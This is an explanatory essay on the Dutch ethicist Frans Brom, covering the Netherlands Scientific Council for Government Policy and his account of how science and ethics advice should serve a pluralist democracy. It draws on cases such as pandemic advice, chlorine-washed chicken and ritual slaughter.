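# Frans Brom on the ethics of scientific advice to government

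## Who is Frans Brom, and what does a scientific advisory council do?

Frans Brom (born 1963) is a Dutch ethicist who studies how scientists and ethicists advise governments. Since August 2015 he has been secretary and director of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy. The council, known by its Dutch initials WRR, is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. In 2017 Brom took up a chair at Utrecht University in the normativity of scientific policy advice. Normativity here means the role of values and norms, as opposed to facts, in research, advice or policy.

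Governments ask researchers questions such as how much health care a country can sustain, or what to do about a new technology. Evidence can help answer these questions but can't settle them, because the answers also depend on what people value, and in a democracy elected politicians are accountable for that choice. Science-based policy advice draws on academic research and leaves the decision to the politicians. Brom writes about how much an adviser can conclude from the evidence and what an ethicist may properly add to it.

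### From animal biotechnology to government advice

Brom studied ethics at the Catholic Theological University in Amsterdam, with a minor in philosophy of law at the city's Free University. He took his doctorate at Utrecht in 1997 with a thesis on animal biotechnology as a moral problem. Its Dutch title, *Onherstelbaar verbeterd*, means roughly "improved beyond repair". He taught and did research in ethics at Utrecht from 1991 to 2007, and held a chair in the ethics of the life sciences at Wageningen from 2004 to 2009. The WRR's biography of Brom also lists several advisory and professional posts, including board member of the Dutch commission on genetic modification and chair of a research ethics advisory group at Unilever.

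In 2007 Brom became head of technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform parliament and public debate. An assessor studying cloned livestock, for instance, would ask how cloning affects farmers, the animals and existing law, and would report to members of parliament while they can still act on the findings. Under a decree in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2009), the institute supplies information to the cabinet, both houses of parliament and interested parties in science, whether or not they ask for it. From 2010 he also held a Utrecht chair in the ethics of technology assessment.

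He left both for the WRR, which announced at the time that the Crown had appointed him by Royal Decree to succeed Wendy Asbeek Brusse from 15 August 2015. The publisher of his *Orienting Public Policy* (2026), which came out on 14 August 2026, still describes him as the council's secretary and director. The publisher also writes that he "has held" the Utrecht chair, so it is unclear whether he still does. The finance professor Dirk Schoenmaker will succeed Corien Prins as chair of the council, a separate post from Brom's, on 1 February 2027, according to the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026).

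### How the WRR works

The WRR began in provisional form in 1972 and was made permanent by an Act of 30 June 1976, the *Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1976). Under the Act, the council supplies the government with scientifically grounded information about developments that may affect society in the longer term. It has to warn in good time of contradictions and likely bottlenecks, formulate the problem in major policy questions, and indicate policy alternatives. The Act gives it no decision-making power.

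The council has between five and eleven members, and had eight in 2022. The Crown appoints them on the nomination of the prime minister, acting with the cabinet, for five-year terms that can be renewed once. The chair works full time, and the others give the council at least two days a week. According to the WRR's statement on its integrity (2017), all members are professors at Dutch universities and none answers to the prime minister's ministry. The directors of the three government planning bureaus and the head of the national statistics office also serve as advisory members.

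The council's independence rests on control of its agenda and texts. According to the WRR's *Independent position*, the national government pays the council's whole budget, but the council needs no permission for its work programme or publications. Article 7a, a later addition to the Act, requires it to consult the prime minister before it fixes the programme. The prime minister can suggest topics during this consultation, and ministers can send formal requests, but the council may decline them.

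The council sometimes declines requests for advice. The WRR's *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2022), a self-assessment for outside evaluators, describes a request from the justice minister for advice on the future of policing. The council chose not to start a formal advisory project and offered a working paper and two meetings instead. In any case, it has to turn away most suggestions because it has room for only about eight projects at once and two or three new ones a year.

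The council may change the question in a request it accepts. Prompted by a motion in parliament, the ministers of finance and health asked whether Dutch health care would remain affordable. The WRR widened this to three kinds of sustainability by also asking whether there would be enough staff and whether public support would hold. The national public health institute made projections for the project. The council sent its report, *Kiezen voor houdbare zorg* ("Choosing sustainable care"), to the prime minister in September 2021, warning in the covering letter that without changes one in three people would have to work in care in forty years' time. Researchers can use their expertise to debate that projection, but which kinds of care should come first is a different sort of question. The council proposed considerations to guide that choice, and urged politicians to take it up and to prepare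 citizens for scarcity.

Projects take from one to three years. A council member leads each project group, and a staff researcher coordinates it. Draft texts go to the staff and then to the council, which meets every two weeks and tries to reach consensus. External reviewers comment on every advisory report, every policy brief and every "exploration", the WRR's name for a publication that puts a new issue on the agenda. If the project group rejects a reviewer's comment, it must explain why to the council. The council then adopts the final text. The procedure is serious, but the WRR picks the reviewers itself, and it looks for some who understand government policy as well as for good scholars. At a journal, an editor with no stake in the text picks the reviewers, so the WRR's review is not quite the same check.

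Reports vary in how far they go towards recommending something. The WRR says it argues for one direction when it has enough support for it, and otherwise does better to set out options. So "advises but does not decide" can describe anything from an impartial survey of possible policies to an argued preference for one of them.

The cabinet decides what to do with each report, and the Act requires the prime minister to inform the council of the cabinet's findings. The WRR says on its website that the Act obliges the government to respond within three months, but neither the 1976 text nor the amended version that the council reprinted in 2022 contains this deadline. An earlier evaluation committee suggested that the council consider publishing a rejoinder when a cabinet response called for one. The council refused because it thought this would draw it too far into politics.

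The council's reports often have little effect on the sitting cabinet. *Ruimte voor bezinning* (2023), the Commissie-Subramaniam's evaluation of the WRR, attributes this to coalition agreements, which tend to fix Dutch policy before a report arrives. One interviewee said that the WRR advises for the next cabinet. The health care report was an exception because it appeared just before the 2021 coalition talks, where it got an immediate response. The evaluators, who spoke to 40 people, 24 of them from outside the WRR, thought highly of the council's reports and found that their influence could last for years and reach well beyond the cabinet. The WRR itself commissioned the evaluation and put the committee together, after consulting the top civil servant at the prime minister's ministry.

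### What the secretary and director does

The Act gives the council an office to assist it, which the secretary runs. In 2022 the office had about 18 full-time posts for researchers and nearly ten for communication and support. Brom is not one of the council's members, who choose the topics and adopt the texts. The WRR lists him separately from them.

The director's role goes beyond administration. He belongs to the presidium, a group of four that includes the chair and meets every week. The presidium prepares council meetings, chooses external reviewers for advisory reports and decides whether to publish working papers. When the council considers new projects, the director weighs the wish to start them against the staff available. He also sits on the management board of the prime minister's ministry, which houses the council's office for administrative purposes. This arrangement is public,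 and the council's members are outside the ministry's hierarchy, but his seat on the board is relevant to judging the WRR's independence.

All this limits what anyone can credit to Brom. A WRR report is the collective work of the council, and his name in the front matter shows only that he was secretary at the time. The council's report on artificial intelligence, *Opgave ai* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), lists six authors, not including Brom, who signed the covering letter to the prime minister with Prins. He very probably had some influence on reports like this one, through the presidium and discussions with staff, but the published texts don't show how much. Policy briefs are easier to attribute because they carry their authors' names. The WRR kept that practice against the advice of its previous evaluators, partly because staff researchers need visible publications for their careers.

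### One adviser or a council

In a 2019 article, Brom compared two models of scientific advice. Governments in the English-speaking world tend to appoint a single chief scientific adviser, as the United Kingdom has done since 1964, while expert committees or councils like the WRR are more common in continental Europe. Brom added that most countries mix the two. Even in Britain, social researchers inside the government also give advice, working alongside the chief advisers.

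Brom counted more than ten strategic advisory councils and more than 25 public knowledge institutes in the Netherlands. The institutes do research too, but their main purpose is to provide services that depend on knowledge, whereas a university exists to add to knowledge. Among these councils and institutes, the WRR takes the questions that belong to no single ministry or policy sector.

A single adviser can answer a minister the same afternoon and is personally responsible for the advice. The WRR needs about two years for an average project, and its members have to agree on a text that none of them might have written alone. In return, the government gets advice that experts from several disciplines have debated and that does not depend on one person's reputation.

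Advisers of both kinds have begun to organise across borders. In 2012 the European Union appointed Anne Glover, previously Scotland's first chief scientific adviser, as its own chief adviser. She began to bring together advisers from the member states, which led to the European Science Advisors Forum (ESAF). Peter Gluckman, then New Zealand's chief science adviser, initiated a worldwide counterpart, the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA). According to Brom, such networks attracted interest because advisers everywhere had seen public doubt about well-established findings, above all on climate change, affect policy.

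The networks also share advice across countries about how to advise governments. ESAF's *New WRR publication* reports on an essay about the use of knowledge in a crisis, which grew out of a conference the WRR held with two other Dutch bodies. The essay recommends, among other things, that advisory bodies guard against science, advice and decision-making becoming too entangled, and says this is especially important as a crisis drags on and politicians take a more prominent part.

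### The Utrecht chair and the main texts

Brom's chair at Utrecht, which dates from 1 May 2017, made this daily practice a subject of research. Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Frans Brom* lists three questions. The first is how the "rationalities" of science, policy and politics, meaning their ways of thinking and arguing, interact in strategic advice. The health care case involved a researcher's projection, a ministry's need for a measure it could carry out, and a party's promise to its voters. A report that makes sense by the standards of only one of these three fields will have little influence.

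The second question, from political philosophy, is how pluralist democracies should build scientific advice into their institutions. Pluralism means lasting disagreement, among citizens about values and among philosophers about moral theory. It therefore matters who appoints the advisers and who sets their agenda, because a body that looks neutral to one group may look partisan to another. The third question concerns the adviser's professional duties, which may differ from those of a university researcher or a civil servant.

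The chair was meant to connect academic work with the practice of the WRR, so Brom has been studying advisory work that he also helps to run. This gives him a view of it that few philosophers have. His involvement is also a reason to test his claims about the value of such advice against evidence from people with less of a stake in it.

His answers are mainly in three texts. The 2019 article argues that science advice needs the humanities, and that the humanities need their own institutions to contribute. A 2025 article discusses the position of the ethicist who advises a democracy divided over values. The 2026 book *Orienting Public Policy* develops a full account of that role, in which ethicists help citizens and politicians disagree more productively but leave the moral conclusions to them.

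## What can science settle for a government, and what must it leave to politics?

Brom addresses this question mainly in the 2019 article on the humanities. He starts with the public doubt that advisers had faced over climate change, although scientists broadly agreed that human activity was warming the planet. He cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who called scientists and think tanks "merchants of doubt" when they spread such doubt on behalf of vested interests. These groups had little need to invent doubts, because scientific findings are always uncertain to some degree and anyone who wants delay can point to an open question.

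Leading scientists responded by restating the consensus more firmly. Brom's example is a 2015 declaration by the World Science Forum, an international meeting on science and policy. The signatories endorsed the reports of the UN's climate panel, called for concerted global action, and declared that sound, independent advice largely improves policy. Brom calls the style "slightly pompous" and observes that the text moves directly from the consensus on warming to the need for more science advice.

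Brom doesn't dispute the consensus itself, but he holds that uncertainty is a property of knowledge as well as a gap in it. Researchers can narrow a particular gap, but other uncertainties will remain or appear. A government that waits for certainty will therefore wait forever, and an adviser who promises certainty is easy for the merchants of doubt to attack. Governments have to learn to decide under uncertainty, and Brom thinks this requires understanding the issue at stake, which more data on the same question can't provide.

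### Limits, boundaries and bounds

Brom then asks what natural science can't do for a government. He takes his terms from Immanuel Kant, through a three-part scheme that Rudolf Makkreel published in 2015.

A discipline's limits are what it does not know yet. The usual response is to fund more research. Brom adds that advisers should first check whether the research question suits the policy problem. For example, a health ministry worried about falling vaccination rates might commission study after study of side effects when the parents' real complaint is that no doctor has time to talk to them.

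A discipline's boundaries mark what its methods cannot reach, however long its researchers work. These boundaries are hard to see from inside the discipline, because its results don't include what its methods can't detect. Studying what lies beyond them takes a different kind of research. Brom quotes the geographer Mike Hulme, who argued that the humanities must study climate change on their own terms, rather than just explain scientific results to the public, and that they won't "solve" climate change either.

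Bounds are questions that expert knowledge cannot decide, however much research is done. Here Brom relies on Peter Gluckman, who wrote that science advice presents what we do and do not know, and that policy has other proper inputs, such as public finances and public opinion. Advisers have to recognise that their advice is one input among several.

The distinction is useful, but the parties to a real dispute may disagree about which category it belongs in. A merchant of doubt typically presents a bound as a limit by saying that we can't decide yet because the science isn't finished. An overconfident expert, by contrast, presents a choice between values as a scientific result. Brom gives no procedure for telling these categories apart, so his terms help an adviser ask which one a dispute belongs in more than they help settle it.

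In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber distinguished "tame" problems, which an expert can define and solve, from "wicked" ones, which are hard to define. Many social issues are wicked because several parties have to act and they want different things. Brom concludes that rational, planned policy, like scientific advice, has limits, and that advisers must allow for people acting unpredictably.

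### From a social issue to a piece of advice

Before researchers can help with a social issue, someone has to turn it into a policy problem, and then into a question that science can answer. Someone then has to turn the findings into advice. Brom described these steps in a keynote to the European Commission's research service at Petten in December 2019. According to the WRR's *Colloquium on evidence-based policy making*, he warned that meaning is lost both when the issue is translated into a scientific question and when the findings are translated into advice. He said that producing evidence is more than "just presenting facts".

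The article illustrates this with chlorine-washed chicken. American processors are allowed to rinse slaughtered chickens in chlorinated water to kill bacteria, but the European Union does not accept the meat. Brom sees the dispute as part of a wider clash of "food cultures" that also covers genetically modified food, animal welfare and the protection of regional product names.

Brom describes the underlying issue as what people regard as edible. The policy problem is what standards food should meet. Because international trade rules rely on scientific risk assessment, this becomes a question about whether the treatment makes the meat dangerous. Each step leaves out part of the previous question. Ideas about what is edible involve religion, custom and identity, but a standard can cover only what an inspector can check. A standard could still cover how farmers keep the birds, but a risk assessment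 covers only harm to health.

Brom says less about how scientific findings are turned back into policy, but meaning could be lost there too. If assessors find no danger at normal levels of consumption, officials may conclude that there is no reason to refuse the meat, which is a claim about trade policy that no toxicologist has tested. Europeans who still refuse it will then look irrational or protectionist. Brom thinks this misreads them, because they object mainly to a way of treating food and to what he calls the American "chemical attitude" to food safety.

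Food regulators use the phrase "other legitimate factors" for social and cultural considerations that they can bring into a decision otherwise based on risk assessment. There is no settled list of these factors, but the economist Julie Caswell, whom Brom quotes, suggested in 2000 that it might include economic interests, food security, animal welfare, environmental effects, consumer acceptance and other ethical concerns. The United States and the EU disagree about whether such factors should count at all, and about whether they belong in the assessment of a risk or in the later decision about how to manage it. Brom attributes the vagueness of the phrase to these differing geopolitical positions, not to muddled concepts. In the case of chlorine-washed chicken, he says, Europe can appeal to the lack of consumer acceptance.

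This restores only part of what was lost, because a conviction about decent food is translated once more, this time into a report on what shoppers will accept. Caswell's list also includes economic interests, so a government that mainly wants to protect its poultry farmers can use the same heading as one with a real cultural objection. A historian could help tell the two apart, for instance by finding out whether the objection is older than the trade dispute.

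### Would institutes of applied humanities help?

Brom's remedy is to recontextualise scientific findings, which means putting them back into the social and historical setting that prompted the question. Humanities scholars would examine where an issue came from and how its meaning shifted at each translation. They would also study how people use scientific advice rhetorically in political debate, a less comfortable subject for advisers.

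Few humanities scholars currently advise governments. Brom hypothesizes that this is because the humanities are too individualistic. Part of the cause is that funders and universities judge the social value of research project by project, which produces small, scattered initiatives. The natural and social sciences have public institutes where experienced researchers learn to work with policymakers, but the humanities have very few. Brom wants institutes of applied humanities to fill this gap.

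The other part is ideological. In *For the humanities to play a stronger role in public policy making*, a short version of the argument for a London School of Economics blog, Brom (2020) reports that colleagues object that the humanities should unmask power structures, not support them. They believe a scholar who joins in science advice helps to disguise power as argument.

Brom considers this a very narrow view of politics. He welcomes critical analysis of science advice, as long as something constructive follows. He also points out that the objectors still take part in politics as citizens and activists, and he fears that this creates an image of "left-wing scholars" who pass off their opinions as scholarship.

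This is a fair reply to scholars who only criticise, but a weaker one to those who fear capture. An institute that depends on a ministry for its budget may learn to avoid questions the ministry dislikes, even if its scholars mean well. The WRR's control over its own agenda and texts suggests one safeguard, but Brom says little about how an institute of applied humanities would protect its independence.

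The article also doesn't show that such institutes would improve advice. Brom gives no example of humanities scholars improving advice, and he doesn't compare advice produced with them to advice produced without them. The chicken dispute shows that risk assessment leaves things out, but an institute might not have helped, because the negotiators presumably already knew that Europeans and Americans think differently about food.

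Sessa and Galvini (2021), in *Recommendations and Measures to Maximise IDR Impact on Society*, made the proposal one of the main parts of a model for an EU-funded project on research across disciplines. Their recommendations came from six workshops with researchers, funders and policymakers, so they are evidence that people are interested in the proposal, but not that it works. Their paper also supports Brom's point that the humanities are marginal, at least in research funding. Social science and humanities partners received between 7 and 8.5 per cent of the annual budget of the EU's research programme from 2016 to 2018, with very little going to the arts and humanities.

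But Sessa and Galvini also report a rival explanation. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, blamed the low participation on the Commission's technocratic attitude and on funding calls whose language put humanities scholars off. If that is right, new institutes won't achieve much until the people who write the calls change how they write them. A harsher sceptic commented under Brom's blog post that its readers should get a chemistry A-level instead. The comment is rude, but nothing in the article refutes it.

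### The pandemic as a test

Within months of the Petten keynote, the Dutch government had to act on a virus that nobody yet understood. The crisis essay *Verwerven, waarderen en wegen* (WRR/GR/ROB, 2021) is about this situation. The WRR published it with the Health Council and the Council for Public Administration after their conference in February 2021. The Dutch title refers to acquiring, assessing and weighing knowledge.

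Ruth Mampuys and Victor Toom, both researchers at the WRR, wrote it, not Brom. A working group of three other people guided them, and their endnotes don't cite Brom.

Mampuys and Toom describe a division of labour in which scientists and planning bureaus acquire knowledge, advisory councils combine and interpret it, and politicians assess and weigh the options. The chairs of the three councils concede in their foreword that this is easier said than done.

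The Dutch cabinet's reliance on its Outbreak Management Team shows why. The team is a scientific committee on infectious diseases, with a core of doctors, epidemiologists, virologists and microbiologists. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said in a television address on 16 March 2020 that experts' advice had guided every measure so far, and that the country should keep steering by the "compass" of scientific knowledge and reliable facts. *De spanningsvolle relatie tussen wetenschap en overheidsbeleid* (de Jong, Coster and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Jan Kluytmans, a member of the team, was uneasy about this because he felt it made the experts responsible for politics and policy.

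Brom's terms fit the episode well, although Mampuys and Toom don't use them. The limit was that nobody knew enough about how the virus spread, which more research could change. The boundary was that epidemiologists could count infections and intensive-care beds, but their methods could not capture what a ban on visitors meant to a lonely resident of a care home. The bound concerned how to weigh different harms. The WRR/GR/ROB essay states that there is no scientific formula for weighing damage to health against bankruptcy or depression, so Rutte's compass could not help with that choice.

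Mampuys and Toom also find it odd that politicians turned scientific findings into policy most directly in the first months, when much of the knowledge was still missing. In the cabinet's defence, hospitals were close to being overwhelmed and public support for the measures was broad. Mampuys and Toom accept that a technocratic approach may be right in an acute phase, but they regard deciding when that phase is over as a political question. Putting health care first was also a political choice, even in March 2020, though talk of a compass made this hard to see.

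The division of roles did suffer. The Dutch Safety Board found that between March and September 2020 the team became more and more responsible for policy instead of advising on it. In a paper for the 2021 conference, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer of the Advisory Council on International Affairs wrote that politicians, in turn, had involved themselves in how the advice came about.

In April 2021 the cabinet went against the team's advice and ended several restrictions, including the curfew. Rutte called it a balancing act in which the risks had to be justifiable. De Jong and colleagues write that by February 2022 the health minister was giving social and economic life the same weight as access to care, and that the team's advice was no longer "sacred".

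### What advisory councils owe a government

Mampuys and Toom conclude that a council should state what its advice is for, make its assumptions and values explicit, and be open about uncertainty. They suggest that this openness can strengthen the authority of officials and people's willingness to follow the rules, but warn that trust may turn into distrust if the uncertainty lasts and the advice keeps changing. They offer little evidence on which effect is stronger. The sociologist Pearl Dykstra, a former EU science adviser who had also spoken at Petten, told the conference that politicians must explain the uncertainty and give their reasons when they depart from the advice, and can't just say they "follow the science".

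The councils should also draw on more disciplines, including economics, law, psychology and ethics. This sounds like Brom's remedy, but participants at the conference saw a danger in it. If a kind of "super-OMT" merged every discipline into a single recommendation, politicians could find its advice very hard to ignore. A minister can at least answer a purely medical recommendation by saying that there is more to life than health. A body giving broader advice might thus take over the weighing that Brom leaves to politics. Mampuys and Toom favour presenting the conflicting perspectives, even if they lead to contradictory advice.

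Their account is less convincing on values. They write that a council can make normative judgements and remain independent, as long as the judgements have a scientific basis. Research can show how closing schools affects pupils and hospital admissions. But if Brom is right about bounds, it can't show how much learning a society should give up to keep a hospital bed free, and calling such a judgement scientific repeats Rutte's mistake.

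Alyt Damstra, who works at the WRR, doubts that politicians always want advice, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. The University of Amsterdam (2024) appointed her to a chair in knowledge and strategic policy advice with the WRR's support, so, like Brom, she studies the kind of work she does. Damstra (2025) argued in *Talk at LNVH Spring Symposium* that a council needs enough distance from the government to stay independent and enough connection with it to be useful. She called the cabinet's use of the Outbreak Management Team the "textbook example" of losing that distance. When politicians leave a decision to scientists, their opponents start attacking the science.

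Damstra's example of lost connection comes from 2024, when the Advisory Council on Migration complained to the asylum minister that nobody had consulted it on major asylum proposals. The few organisations that were consulted had one week to respond instead of the usual six to eight. The argument used by the merchants of doubt is also still in use. Damstra mentions a Dutch minister who said that climate science was not fully settled, and she remarks that this is true "because science never is".

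In her essay *Van raad naar daad*, Damstra recommends role stability and agility for advisory councils. A council should know its task and leave political choices to politicians, but if ministers won't listen, it can turn to civil servants, local authorities and the public. Cuppen and van Est (2026), the director and the research coordinator of the Rathenau Instituut, where Brom used to work, replied in *Op herontdekkingstocht*. They agree with both recommendations but ask what role stability and agility require when democracy is under pressure.

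Cuppen and van Est disagree with Damstra most clearly about scientists who protest. Damstra sees professors who block a motorway in their gowns as mixing up their roles. Cuppen and van Est discuss Reyer Gerlagh, an economist and former member of the UN climate panel, who joined such a protest in a white lab coat because he thought governments had neglected climate research for decades. They ask whether he was acting precisely as a scientist by holding politicians to account for ignoring the evidence. They use the political scientist Roger Pielke's typology of advisers' roles to describe his protest as a deliberate change of role based on a moral conviction.

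Conviction alone is a poor guide, since a scientist with the opposite politics may feel just as strongly. Cuppen and van Est therefore propose a compass for public institutes that combines scientific quality, relevance to society and a commitment to democracy. An institute with this compass leaves policy choices to politicians, but it isn't neutral about whether citizens can debate those choices freely. They write that if a Dutch government destroyed the conditions for such debate, the Rathenau Instituut would no longer be willing or able to do its work, and agility would mean giving up its role. For now, they place the Netherlands in a twilight zone, with broad trust in science alongside fierce criticism of scientists. They don't say how an institute would know when to give up its role.

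## How should an ethicist advise a democracy that disagrees about values?

Brom's account of ethicists starts from the same typology that Cuppen and van Est applied to a protesting economist. Roger Pielke set it out in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker* to describe how scientists can deal with policymakers. Brom asks what happens to Pielke's roles when the advice is about values.

### Pielke's four roles for scientists

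In *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2016) summarises the roles. The pure scientist shares facts and takes no interest in the decision. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions without telling them what to prefer. The issue advocate argues for one course of action. The honest broker widens, or at least clarifies, the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

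Pielke likes to explain these advisory roles with the example of a visitor who asks the locals where to eat. In a talk covered by The Working Waterfront, he described a pure scientist who gave the visitor the US government's guide to a healthy diet, which was of little help. The arbiter named three or four places that serve lobster on the water. The advocate recommended McDonald's, perhaps because a nephew works there. The honest broker offered a list to choose from.

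Honest brokers are not always necessary. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke writes that advocacy groups together sometimes cover all the available choices, and that brokers are most useful when politics is gridlocked or the issue is highly specialised. He also describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who disguises advocacy as science. Ethicists may find this role especially hard to avoid. Listeners can notice when a toxicologist moves from science to fairness, but they lack that cue with an ethicist, whose subject already includes fairness.

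Pielke's scheme also depends on two views of democracy, which a review in American Scientist explains. In the first, which he names after James Madison, interest groups compete, and scientists use their knowledge to help one group or another. In the second, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts use their knowledge to show decision-makers their options. The reviewer thought "guided democracy" might be a better name for the second view.

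### Four roles for ethicists

Brom (2025), in *Ethicists in Animal Welfare Policy*, adapts Pielke's roles into four roles for ethicists. The pure philosopher develops ethical theory without engaging directly with policy. The ethics advocate defends a particular position based on a foundational theory. The ethics facilitator clarifies disagreements so that people can debate them with reasons. The engaged philosopher reframes a discussion to expand the policy options. These are ideal types, so a real ethicist may fit more than one.

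The engaged philosopher resembles Pielke's honest broker, but ethics has no exact equivalent of his science arbiter. A toxicologist can tell a minister whether a dose is harmful, but an ethicist who says whether a practice is wrong takes a position that other competent ethicists reject. The facilitator can only report what the disagreement is about, although many ministers would like more than that.

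In *A conceptual cartography*, from the 2026 book, Brom organises the roles along two dimensions. The first runs from deliberative to agonistic conceptions of democracy. Deliberative democrats think political decisions get their legitimacy from citizens who give each other reasons and are prepared to change their minds. Agonistic democrats think conflict between values is permanent, and that a healthy democracy gives opponents a fair place to contest their differences. The second dimension runs from foundational to contextual-pluralist ethics. A foundational ethicist derives conclusions from one theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. A contextual pluralist starts from the situation and accepts that several moral considerations may count, none of which always takes priority.

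In *The ethics advocate*, Brom defends the advocate's place in a democracy, using the utilitarian argument about infanticide in the care of newborns as a hard case. Brom holds that controversy is essential to this role because moral progress depends on people questioning common morality. But ethicists who want to influence society must also take responsibility for the practical implications of their claims, and can't call a theory mere speculation if they mean it to shape policy.

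A well-known episode shows how hard this condition is to apply. The bioethicists Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva were widely criticised for publishing a defence of what they called "after-birth abortion". *Truth and consequences* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2023) quotes their open letter in reply, in which they said that they had never meant to suggest a change in the law and had written for fellow bioethicists. In Brom's terms, they were claiming to be pure philosophers. That may well have been their intention, but the public had read them as advocates, and authors can't undo an article's effects by explaining what role they meant to play.

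### Ritual slaughter and the risk of being used

Brom uses ritual slaughter to illustrate the dangers of a polarised debate. Dutch law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, with an exception for Jewish and Muslim rites. In June 2011 the lower house voted for a proposal by Marianne Thieme, leader of the Party for the Animals, to end the exception. Valenta writes that agriculture minister Henk Bleker instead proposed a covenant in which the state, the religious communities and the slaughterhouses would agree on ways to reduce the animals' suffering. The senate rejected the ban.

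Members of the lower house had different understandings of the question they were voting on. *Ritual Slaughter, Animal Welfare and the Freedom of Religion*, an analysis of their debate, distinguishes three ways of talking about slaughter without stunning: as an outdated practice, as "ritual torture", and as a legitimate religious practice. Someone who accepts the second description will see hardly anything left to weigh.

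Ethicists disagree about it too. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that a ban does not violate religious freedom because neither the Koran nor the Torah obliges anyone to eat meat. When the Dutch food safety authority again called for a ban in 2015, the animal ethicist Bernice Bovenkerk told the Wageningen magazine Resource (2015) that this was short-sighted. She said believers have a right to eat meat, and religious slaughter is a manifestation of their faith that conflicts with the value of animal welfare.

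More research on pain would not end the dispute. ulAin and Whiting (2017), in *Is a “Good Death” at the Time of Animal Slaughter*, examine this kind of slaughter as an "essentially contested concept", a term from political theory for ideas, such as democracy or religion, whose meaning people keep disputing. Scientists have tried to document what the animal experiences in its last few seconds, while others in the debate talk about the cultural and religious meaning of food. The question has been unresolved in Europe and North America for more than a century.

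Brom worries that in such a debate others will use an ethicist's work in divisive narratives. He connects this with populism, which he says portrays politics as an antagonistic struggle instead of a deliberation. For instance, an argument about the suffering of sheep can serve a politician who mainly wants to make life unpleasant for Muslims. LSE's *The ethical quandary of non-stun animal slaughter* expresses a fear that some supporters of a British ban on the practice act from religious animus.

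Brom argues that ethicists must make sure their contributions foster open, inclusive and reflective deliberation. This is a lot to ask, since ethicists can't control who quotes them. Singer's argument is equally good or bad whoever repeats it, and it would be odd to withhold it because the wrong people might agree. But an ethicist can state which conclusions the argument doesn't support, and correct politicians who draw them anyway. Dutch ethicists may soon have reason to do this, because the member of parliament Esther Ouwehand, in *Memorie van toelichting*, has defended a new bill that would require stunning in all cases.

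### What a facilitator and an engaged philosopher do

In *Ethics facilitator*, Brom returns to the dispute over chlorine-washed chicken and introduces a practical tool for the facilitator, the ethical matrix. Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at Nottingham, devised it to help people make decisions about new technologies. The rows of this table list the groups that a decision affects, and the columns list three principles: wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. The user writes in each cell what the principle requires for that group. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) describes it as an aid to rational thought and democratic deliberation, "not a substitute for them".

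A matrix for ritual slaughter would put the animal's pain under wellbeing and believers' freedom to follow their religion's dietary rules under autonomy. Under fairness, someone might ask why the law should restrict a small religious minority while most farm animals suffer for cheaper meat. The table makes it harder to overlook a group and shows that the two sides are defending different values, but it doesn't determine how much weight each entry should get.

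The matrix also leaves out history. Germany's Nazi government effectively banned kosher slaughter in 1933, and a Dutch senator who doesn't know this may not understand why some Jewish citizens find a ban threatening. For this sort of reason, Brom thinks ethical analysis has to go beyond the matrix to the social, historical, legal, political and factual context. He develops this into six questions for interpreting a policy debate. He had called for the same attention to context in science advice in 2019. He adds that facilitators must engage with deeper philosophical questions without letting theoretical complexity obscure clear moral responsibilities.

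The engaged philosopher starts from the facilitator's map and tries to find a way out of the deadlock. Brom's example in *Engaged philosopher* is a 2005 report on animal experiments by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. Its working party included people with sharply different views on such research. The report reconstructed four typical positions, ranging from anything goes to ending all harmful experiments, with two more qualified positions in between. Brom thinks such reconstructions, clearer concepts and use of the existing ethical literature can make policy advice more robust.

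An older article that Brom wrote with Bovenkerk and Babs van den Bergh illustrates how clarifying a concept can improve an argument without settling it. They discussed an imaginary product of genetic engineering, lumps of living chicken flesh that do nothing but lay eggs. Some people feel that there would be something wrong with this, and animal ethicists use the notion of "animal integrity" to explain why. They concluded that the notion can't do everything its supporters want, but that it has enough substance to make reasoned argument possible.

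Brom separates two levels of public reasoning about such issues. On the substantive level, people debate the ethical question itself, such as whether humans may harm animals to gain medical knowledge. On the governance level, they work out practical ways to manage a disagreement that persists. An opponent of all animal experiments and a researcher who depends on them won't agree on the substance, but both might support independent inspection and more money for alternatives. The Dutch covenant on ritual slaughter fits the governance level well because it required nobody to give up a conviction.

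An ethicist who has helped design a licensing system will find it awkward to say that the system licenses something wrong. Brom therefore wants philosophers who work with policymakers to keep enough distance from them to go on challenging established policy. A standing institution might make that easier. In *A Proposal for a UK Ethics Council for Animal Policy*, McCulloch and Reiss (2018) argue that the British government's advisers on farm animal welfare lack the expertise for moral questions such as badger culling. After reviewing the Nuffield Council and the Dutch Council on Animal Affairs, they propose a separate ethics council.

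### Orientational ethics and the democratic ethos

The book's positive proposal starts from pluralism. A government can't settle its citizens' disagreement about values by consulting a philosopher, because philosophers disagree too. Brom opens *Ethics and public policy* with a report on climate justice, written by the WRR rather than by him, and uses it to show how ethical analysis can clarify a policy's normative assumptions without prescribing the outcome.

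Brom calls his alternative orientational ethics. *Philosophical reflection in orientational ethics* treats moral theories as resources for reflection, not as foundations for policy, and describes three stages in how people come to terms with their convictions. In assimilation, they take on convictions by living in a moral community. In acquisition, they systematise these convictions into theories, and since they can do this in several ways, pluralism is inevitable. In appropriation, philosophers step back from the contest between theories and develop a reflective attitude that allows dialogue across differences. On this account, a utilitarian can still contribute a great deal to a debate by asking who suffers and how much, but can't expect the theory to settle it.

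In *A roadmap for ethics advice for public policy*, Brom turns the approach into guiding questions for three activities. Explicating means setting out the values and stakeholders in an issue, the facts, and what ethicists have already written about it. Engaging means clarifying the disagreement, exploring common ground and identifying policy options that people can tolerate. Orienting draws on equality, dignity, the rule of law and philosophical reflection.

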